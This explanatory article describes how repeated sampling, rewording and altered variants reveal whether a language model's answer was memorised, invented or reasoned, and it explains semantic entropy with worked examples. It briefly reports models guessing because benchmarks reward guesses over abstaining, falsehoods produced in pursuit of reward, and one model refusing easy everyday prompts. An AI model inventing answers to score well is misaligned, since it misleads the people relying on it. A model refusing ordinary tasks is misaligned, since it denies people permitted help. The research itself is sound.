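# Telling memorised, made-up and reasoned answers apart by questioning a language model repeatedly

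## Where can a model's answer come from?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it answers a question by continuing it. The model may reproduce an answer from its training text, invent a plausible one, or work one out from the question. A reader who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which of these happened. The difference matters because a recalled solution to an exam problem is poor evidence that the model can solve the next problem, and an invented fact can look exactly like a real one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging models by final answers alone, because a count of correct answers gives little help in diagnosing the process behind any one of them. A tester can get more evidence by sending the same request many times, rewording it or altering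 its details, and comparing the answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models store and recall facts, includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis, and the club was in Manchester. But Sheffield also had a Boardwalk, and the Clash made their debut in that building, so a model that answers "the Clash" may have taken the question to be about Sheffield. The question should therefore name the city before it is used.

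In one school problem, a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 39 pencils, and the student has to work out how many are left. The shop started with 17 × 24 = 408 pencils, so 369 are left. A variant is a copy of the problem with changed details and a newly computed answer. For example, with 18 boxes instead of 17, the answer is 432 − 39 = 393.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which nobody can determine from the rest of the training text, from systematic ones, like the results of arithmetic. Where Oasis first played is arbitrary because nothing else about the band implies it, so a model without access to that fact or to strong clues can only guess. The number 369 is systematic because it follows from the question itself, although a model may also have stored it.

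### Tokens, temperature and written reasoning

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that", so "all" is the most likely next word, but more than half of the draws produce a different one.

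A complete answer drawn in this way is a sample. Small differences early in a sample can have large effects later, because the model conditions each token on those before it. If the first token drawn in reply to the Boardwalk question is "The", the answer is more likely to become the Stone Roses than Oasis.

Temperature, written τ, controls how much randomness enters each draw. The software divides every score $u_i$ by τ before applying softmax, so that token $i$ gets the probability

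$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from .44 at temperature 1 to .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1, while at 10 the words are almost equally likely. By these figures, two independent draws would agree about one time in three at temperature 1 and about nine times in ten at 0.1. Agreement between samples therefore depends on the temperature as well as on what the model has learned, so ten identical answers at a temperature near zero are weak evidence of what it has learned.

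Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A single pass through the network produces one token and has a fixed depth of computation, however hard the question is. Nwadike and colleagues explain that intermediate steps get around this limit because the model writes down partial results and uses them in later computation, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem. For example, if a problem requires multiplying 17 by 24 and then subtracting, a model that has written "17 × 24 = 408" only has the subtraction left to do.

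An answer that follows written reasoning may still be memorised. For example, a model can write a paragraph about Manchester bands of the 1990s and then give a memorised answer, "Oasis". Calderon and colleagues asked models for facts that take no multi-step derivation, with and without written reasoning, which they call thinking. In models trained to think, the reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not reliably produce directly, and at most about a fifth of the facts that it had apparently not stored. They conclude that the reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored, though they do not rule out some inference from related facts.

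### Memorised, confabulated and reasoned answers

A *memorised answer* is one that a model produces because it stored that question, text or fact during training. It tends to stay the same when the question is repeated. It also tends to stay the same when the question changes in a way that should change the answer. For example, a model that has stored the pencil problem with its solution may well still answer 369 when the problem is changed to 18 boxes.

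A *reasoned answer* is one that the model works out from the content of the question, so it changes correctly when the question changes. In the pencil example, a model that reasons answers 369 for seventeen boxes and 393 for eighteen, and it gives the same answers if the pencils are changed to crayons.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this contrast to interpret cases where models solved problems from MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, without any written reasoning. The models might have calculated the answers silently, or they might have seen the problems in training. The paper proposes editing the questions to help tell which. If an edit slightly changes a question's meaning, a model that recalls the answer should repeat it, while a model that reasons should give a new one. If the question is only paraphrased, a model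 that reasons should still answer correctly, but one that relies on recall may fail.

Sensitivity to paraphrase is a better sign of stored wording than of stored facts. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence that typically survives only small changes in wording. Calderon and colleagues tested recall of facts, comparing wording close to the source text with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect. A model that still answers "Oasis" to a reworded Boardwalk question may be remembering a fact without remembering any particular sentence.

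Editing also has a weakness on factual questions. Replacing the Boardwalk with another club changes the right answer, but a model that has memorised both facts will get both right. A correct change is evidence of reasoning only if the new answer is unlikely to have been in the training text, which is easier to arrange with numbers than with bands.

A model can also make up an answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word *confabulation* for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. In their example, a model given identical instructions and asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Kalai, Nachum and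 colleagues (2025) give a clearer case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the true date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues offer two reasons why a model might invent a date even when the prompt gives it the option to abstain. First, the training text contains too little evidence for the model to learn rare, arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a model trained only on it should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up rewarding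 guesses.

*Hallucination* is the wider term, covering any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from errors that a model learned consistently from bad data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. All of these can produce a stable error, a false answer that the model repeats across samples. Asking three times exposed the invented birthday, but it would not expose a misconception that appeared a thousand times in the training text.

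### Origin is separate from correctness

An answer from any of the three origins can be true or false. The table uses the two examples, but the false memory in it is hypothetical.

| Origin | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Stored fact: "Oasis", learned from text about the club | Memorised falsehood: a wrong band that many web pages name |
| Made up | Lucky guess: "Oasis" in this sample, other bands in the next ones | Confabulation: a wrong band that changes from sample to sample |
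| Reasoned | Sound calculation: 408 − 39 = 369 | Reasoning slip: 408, because the model left out the subtraction |

The lucky guess is the easiest to misjudge. Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation only for wrong answers, but a correct guess can come from the same process, and a grader who sees one sample will count it as knowledge. A reasoning slip causes the opposite mistake, because the grader sees a wrong answer and misses the reasoning behind it. A model that always leaves out the subtraction answers 408 for 17 boxes and 432 for 18. Both answers are wrong in the same way, but the second is higher by exactly 24, as it should be with one more box, so the model plainly used the numbers in the question. A model that repeats a memorised 369 for the 18-box variant is also wrong, but its answer hasn't changed with the number of boxes.

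A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is of its response, and cites growing evidence that models can have the knowledge and still answer incorrectly. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. By that standard, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. So a model may invent a band for the Boardwalk when it has stored "Oasis" but can't recall it in response to that particular question.

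### One answer can have several origins

An answer to the pencil problem can combine memory and reasoning. A model may well remember from many exercises that it should multiply the number of boxes by the pencils in each and subtract the pencils that are gone. It then reasons out the result by applying this method to numbers it has never seen together. A biography can mix origins more freely, with a recalled birthplace in one sentence and an invented prize in the next. We therefore have to ask where each claim or step came from, rather than where the whole text came from. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) goes further and examines individual tokens.

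An answer that mixes memory and reasoning can also go wrong when the model applies a familiar method to a question it doesn't fit. *League of LLMs* (2025) describes a question about a Dirichlet series, a kind of infinite sum from number theory. The model DeepSeek-R1 tried to rewrite the sum as an infinite product, a well-known technique for series with a multiplicative structure, such as the Riemann zeta function. This series did not have that structure, and the result was wrong. The paper counts 22 similar mistakes among 280 responses (7.9%) and attributes them to models mistaking a new question for a classic one. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on what the errors look like, and a model that misjudged the series while reasoning from scratch could have written the same product.

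Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to search for a solution to its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st. They call the second case *comprehension* and place it between memorisation and reasoning. A test based on changed questions cannot distinguish comprehension from reasoning. If the model that has seen 10,000 problems answers 393 for 18 boxes, and is also correct for other numbers, its answers count as reasoned by the definition above, however routine the procedure has become.

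### What a tester can observe

How much a tester can find out depends on their access to the model, which comes in three levels. With *outputs only*, the tester sends prompts and reads replies. A test that needs only this is called a black-box test. With *token probabilities*, the tester also sees the probability the model assigned to each token, and can read off the chance that a reply begins with "Oasis" instead of estimating it from a hundred samples. With *internal activations*, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, the tester can look for traces of recall or calculation inside the model. In practice, this requires having the model's weights or working for its developer.

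Token probabilities are convenient but easy to misread. They apply to wordings, so "Oasis" and "It was Oasis" split the probability of one answer between them. Semantic entropy addresses this by measuring how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues devised a version that needs only outputs, because GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time. Probabilities can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning. After the line "408 − 39 = 369", the final answer 369 will have a probability close to 1, even if the model would have reached a different number by different reasoning on a fresh attempt. Testing how stable the answer is therefore requires sampling the reasoning again too.

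Commercial services differ in what they allow. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists temperatures from 0 to 2, up to 128 answers per request, and log probabilities for as many as 20 likely tokens at each position. It also says that support varies between models, especially newer reasoning models, and that even a fixed seed does not guarantee identical results. Anthropic's current models are more restricted. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out the temperature setting. Users of these models also cannot switch thinking off or write the opening words of the model's reply. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the service omits the text of that model's thinking by default. A tester can still repeat, reword and alter the questions, and can turn the effort setting down so that the model thinks less.

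Most detection methods produce a score, and researchers often compare them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The meaning of an AUROC depends on what counts as a positive case. Farquhar and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a positive, which includes memorised falsehoods and reasoning slips as well as confabulations, and they count a lucky guess as a negative. Their AUROC therefore measures how well a method finds errors, which is not quite the same as finding out where an answer came from.

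## Why is a single answer not enough?

Suppose a tester sends the pencil problem to a model once and gets back "369". The answer is correct, but the tester doesn't know how often the model would give it, because the reply is one random draw from the replies the model might have written. The tester also doesn't know whether the model recalled 369, calculated it or guessed it, because the answer looks the same in each case. Sending the prompt again, however many times, shows how often the answer comes up but may not show how the model produced it.

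### One answer is one draw

A model that fails on a prompt with probability $p$ gets $n$ independent tries right in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. After seeing such a run, a tester can work out how high the failure rate could be before the run becomes surprising. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every failure rate that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The rates that remain satisfy

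$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side a one-sided 95% upper bound. It falls slowly as the run gets longer:

| Correct answers, with no errors | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One correct answer rules out almost nothing. Even a model that fails a quarter of the time would answer correctly ten times out of ten in about one of every 18 runs of ten. Nine correct answers out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. For long runs without errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by $n$, where $n$ is the number of answers.

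The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so each one needs a new conversation. In the same conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier answer, which the model may repeat. The bound also applies only to the exact prompt and settings the tester used. For example, a hundred correct answers for 17 boxes put no limit on how often the model fails with 18.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

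Setting the temperature to zero doesn't entirely remove the problem. The softmax formula can't divide by zero, so at this setting software usually takes the highest-scoring token at every step. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more figures but still round, and a model's scores are sums of many terms. The order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, so the same prompt may get slightly different scores when the server is busy.

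Most of these differences are harmless. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word. This is more likely to happen at some point in a long piece of written reasoning, and it is one reason a fixed random seed can't guarantee identical results. A provider may also change the model, or the hidden instructions that come before the user's prompt, between requests.

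Even an answer that a model repeats every time may not be its most probable one. For example, a model might start its reply to the Boardwalk question with "The" 40% of the time and with "Oasis" 35% of the time, and half of the replies starting with "The" might continue with "Stone Roses". At temperature 1, the model would answer Oasis 35% of the time and the Stone Roses 20% of the time. At temperature zero, it would take the most probable word at each step and answer "The Stone Roses" every time. A tester who saw a hundred of these identical replies would not learn that Oasis was the more probable answer.

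### Right at least once, or right every time

Researchers summarise repeated tries in two ways. *Pass@k* is the probability that a model is right at least once in $k$ tries, and *pass^k* is the probability that it is right every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = q^k.$$

A model that is right 97% of the time has a 99.9999% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4) and about an 88.5% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). So it looks perfect to a mathematician who needs one good proof out of four, but rather unreliable to a company that needs all four calls to work.

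Pass@k is a poor guide to knowledge when a question has few plausible answers. A model that picks at random among four bands names the right one at least once in four tries 68% of the time, but it gets all four tries right only 0.4% of the time. Pass^k therefore exposes guesses much better, but it doesn't separate memory from reasoning, because a well-memorised answer and a sound calculation can both score close to 100%.

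### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used both measures on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that have different names, order or layout but the same underlying task. Only some variants have the same answer as the original. Four people independently tried each original question without a calculator or the web, and 90.8% of their answers were correct.

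The researchers drew six samples per prompt, using each provider's default settings for randomness. To estimate pass^4, they took the share of all possible sets of four samples in which every answer was correct. With $c$ correct answers out of six, this is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A prompt scores 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if three or fewer are. The score for a family, *family pass^4*, is the product of the scores for its four prompts. It estimates the probability that the model gets 16 tries right, four on each prompt. A family with just one wrong answer across its four prompts scores only 1/3.

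The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The table shows their results and those of two lower-ranked models.

| Model | One try | Four tries on one prompt, all correct | Sixteen tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
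| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on one try become large over sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. If refusals and other replies without an answer counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's family score would rise to 67.4%.

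The top models still do better than they would if their errors were independent. Sixteen independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 61% of the time, well below the observed 85.8%. The models do better because their failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra shows this most clearly. It is right on 97.8% of single tries and right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of prompts, so extra tries hardly ever help. It makes stable errors on about 2% of prompts, getting them wrong nearly every time. By contrast, four tries raise Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's chance of at least one success from 68.7% to 83.6%. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family scores to prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and half to prompts with mixed results.

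For 16 of the 18 models, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries at a family of four prompts was at least 99.3%. The researchers conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the ability. That seems too generous for some prompts, because the measure pools all four, and a model that always fails one but always solves the other three still scores 100%. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three prompts 11 times in total. The researchers had checked that the variant was unambiguous and had the same logic as the others, but it may still be harder.

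An AI judge labelled about 73% of the wrong answers as mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which have little to do with memory or invention. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the researchers had changed. Some of these look like memorised answers. The scores overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a panel had failed.

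### Asking the same questions every day

Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks of the project. The staff annotated the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in different ways. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, there were five models. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five chatbots in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk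 testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from the same month.

Full Fact found that the models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which the model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Someone who asked only once could easily have missed these inconsistencies.

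If each model answered each question once a day, ten weeks would produce about 70 answers per question. A run of 70 without an error would put the failure rate below about 4%, provided that nothing else changed. That is a lot to assume over ten weeks, because a company can update its model, a government can change the policy in question, and a chatbot that searches the web can find new pages. New pages don't always bring a correction. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about that content and those claims. To separate random variation from change over time, a tester should ask several times on the same day as well as on different days.

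### The same answer can have different origins

Even if the tester could draw unlimited samples and so learn exactly how often the model answers 369, they still might not know where the answer comes from.

Imagine two models. Model A has stored the pencil problem with its solution, and model B works the answer out. Each replies "369" in 97% of samples and gives the same few wrong numbers, equally often, in the rest. Any set of replies from this prompt is then exactly as likely to come from A as from B:

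$$\frac{P(\text{replies} \mid \text{A})}{P(\text{replies} \mid \text{B})} = 1.$$

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A million samples of the original question would not help the tester choose, because they are equally likely under both explanations. One reply to the 18-box variant could be more informative, because B would probably change its answer and A would not.

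Real models may not match so neatly, and their errors can show how they reached an answer. For example, 379 could be a slip in subtracting 39 from 408, which suggests that the model was calculating. A model that recalls the answer may be more likely to produce a number from some other exercise. But a reliable model makes few errors, so the tester has few of these clues. Its written reasoning may not show whether it calculated or recalled the answer either, since a stored solution can include the working.

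Repeating the question is better at exposing guesses. Suppose a model rounds the problem to 400 minus 40, places the answer in the 360s, and picks the last digit at random. It will answer 369 about one time in ten, and its wrong answers the rest of the time will show that it is guessing. But an invented answer can also be stable. A model that gives 1 January for every birthday it doesn't know is consistent, and it is correct for anyone born on that day. A tester who asks only about such a person can't tell the model's replies from knowledge.

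To find out where a stable answer comes from, a tester has to change the wording, the details of the problem, or whether the model can write out its reasoning, rather than just resample the same prompt.

### What one answer can establish

Some questions need asking only once because anyone can check the answer. Kelly and colleagues contrast their easy prompts with recent achievements in mathematics, including a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Its proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is true, regardless of how many attempts the proof took or whether parts of it came from memory. Readers can also check a counterexample directly, or check the factors of a large number by multiplying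 them together.

A single answer can also be evidence of how the model produced it if recall and guessing are both very unlikely. Suppose a tester picks two ten-digit numbers at random and asks for their product. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, so the training text almost certainly doesn't contain this one, and a guess at a 19- or 20-digit product would almost certainly be wrong. A correct answer was therefore almost certainly calculated, and the tester only has to make sure that the model had no calculator or other software to do it. "369" is much weaker evidence because it is short and the problem may have appeared in a textbook. A proof that nobody had written before falls in between, because the model can't have recalled the whole proof but may have recalled many of its steps.

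A single wrong answer shows that a model doesn't always get a question right, but not how often it fails or whether it would make the same mistake again. No number of correct answers can prove that the model always gets the question right.

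## What does asking the same question many times show?

Asking the same question many times shows how much a model's answers vary. A model that is guessing will often change its answer from one sample to the next, so wide variation suggests guessing. The usual measure of this variation is *semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed and tested in *Nature* a year later. It detects invented answers fairly well, but it can't detect when a model gives the same false answer every time, which even recent models do.

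### How to calculate semantic entropy

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Six replies name Oasis, three name the Stone Roses and one names Happy Mondays. The Oasis replies may use different words, such as "Oasis", "It was Oasis" and "The band was Oasis", so a program that compares the text of the replies will find more than three answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by counting meanings, in four steps:

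1. Draw the samples. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten per question at temperature 1, changing nothing but the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. The program compares each new answer with the first one in every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
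4. Calculate the entropy of the group probabilities.

Another language model usually judges the entailment in step 2. It needs the question as well as the answers, because "Oasis" means the same as "The band was Oasis" only in reply to a question about a band.

If $x$ is the question, $s$ is an answer and $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, steps 3 and 4 are

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

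The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long answers much less probable than short ones. To compensate, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, although they admit this has little theoretical justification. They also rescale the group totals to add up to 1, because ten samples never include every possible answer.

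A tester who can't see token probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. This version is called discrete semantic entropy, and it performed about as well in their experiments. For the ten replies about the Boardwalk, the calculation is:

| Meaning | Replies | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| The Stone Roses | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Happy Mondays | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
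| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. A tester can interpret the entropy by raising $e$ to it. Since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5, these replies are as spread out as random picks from two or three equally likely bands.

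The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, to which some samples answered 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Whether the two answers should count as the same depends on how precise an answer the person asking needs.

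### How well it finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence, without any source text. For each question, the researchers also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

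Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about four times in five. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.1. Asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on its internal activations scored 0.687.

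The method picks up disagreements like those among LLaMA 2 70B's answers to a biology question about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. One sampled answer was that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it regulates the exchange of genetic material between chromosomes, and a third that it regulates lipid metabolism. All three are fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

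These AUROCs include errors of every kind, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. But the figures may not apply to a current model with a search tool, because the models tested date from 2023 and the researchers withheld the source passages to make the questions harder.

Other methods also use disagreement between samples. *SelfCheckGPT* (Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, 2023) treats variation across replies as a sign of hallucination and needs no external database. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared several detectors on 600 responses from four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. One detector, which followed the same idea as SelfCheckGPT, broke five samples into claims and, for each pair of samples, divided the number of shared claims by the total number of distinct claims in the pair. Its AUROC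 was 0.638. Semantic entropy did worse on these models and tended to give correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. The study is small, but its results are a good reason to test a detector on questions with known answers before relying on it for a new model.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography makes many claims, so two samples can differ without disagreeing, as when one describes a person's family and the other describes their career. If a tester resampled each sentence, this difference would look like uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by turning each claim into questions that it would answer.

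A language model first lists the factual claims in the text. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, and the program calculates the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The score for the claim is the average over its six questions. Suppose a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, and the new answers to "Where was she born?" are Leeds, Leeds and York. Counting the original claim, three of the four answers are Leeds, so the entropy for that question is 0.56 nats.

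The researchers tried this on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. GPT-4 often declined to answer the follow-up questions, so the researchers set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers included a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

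The method takes a lot of computation, because it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. It also depends on the quality of the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of a claim. The researchers found that the question-writing step caused most of the method's errors. Still, the method gives a separate score to each claim in a text that may mix recalled facts with invented ones.

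### Getting by with fewer samples

Even ten samples can give a misleading estimate of semantic entropy. If a model names Oasis 90% of the time and the Stone Roses 10% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. But in about 35% of tests all ten samples will name Oasis, and the estimate will be 0. With only two samples, the discrete estimate can only be 0 or 0.69.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate that allows for answers the tester hasn't seen yet. It starts with a belief about how the model's probability might be divided among $K$ possible meanings, and updates that belief after each sample. If meaning $j$ has come up $c_j$ times in $N$ samples, the expected entropy is

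$$E[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(1 + \alpha + c_j).$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the starting belief. For example, with three possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any samples. It falls to 0.78 after two matching samples and to 0.47 after ten. Entropy calculated from simple counts would be 0 in both cases, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten.

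The full method also uses token probabilities. A meaning is at least as probable as the answers already seen that express it. If the model gives the exact reply "Oasis" a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, so one sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. Since the number of possible meanings is unknown, the method averages over plausible values, which it learns from 200 training questions. The tester can then sample each question until the estimate is precise enough, using more samples only on the questions that need them.

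Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three chat or instruction-tuned models and four of the datasets from the *Nature* study. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the earlier method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is largest when samples are few. With two samples per question, the method's AUROC for Llama 2 on the trivia questions was 0.737, compared with 0.670 for simple counts. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. A tester who sees only the replies, without token probabilities, can still use the formula above, but the researchers found those probabilities were key to their good results. Other researchers save samples by training a classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations.

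### When the model repeats the same error

Entropy measures how much the samples agree, so even a better estimate of it can't reveal an error that every sample repeats. If all five samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all five gave the correct answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

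Common misconceptions are especially hard to detect this way. TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong, and models can learn the same mistakes from what people write. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on these questions, using five samples for each. The average was higher for incorrect answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), as expected, but both values are close to 0, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

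*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger, and that four common types of detector had clear weaknesses in detecting them. Coding agents also repeat their mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four models several times on each of 50 programming tasks. Llama 4 made consistent but wrong fixes on 33 of the tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 19. Their wrong fixes on these tasks were much more alike from run to run than their fixes on tasks where the results varied.

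Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, show how such an error can arise. They asked multiple-choice questions about documents that give familiar words a special meaning, but left out the definition. In one real contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in a list at the end, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause may answer that the distributor must also report unauthorised use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

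For a more controlled test, the researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to answer 761 questions about these vocabularies without giving it the definitions, and its first answer was wrong on 229. They then drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 1. On 93 of the 229 questions (41%), all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and a majority vote was wrong on 142. On a subset of 456 questions, the entropy of the votes had an AUROC of 0.62. It fell to 0.56 on questions about common words given a new meaning, which also caused the most errors.

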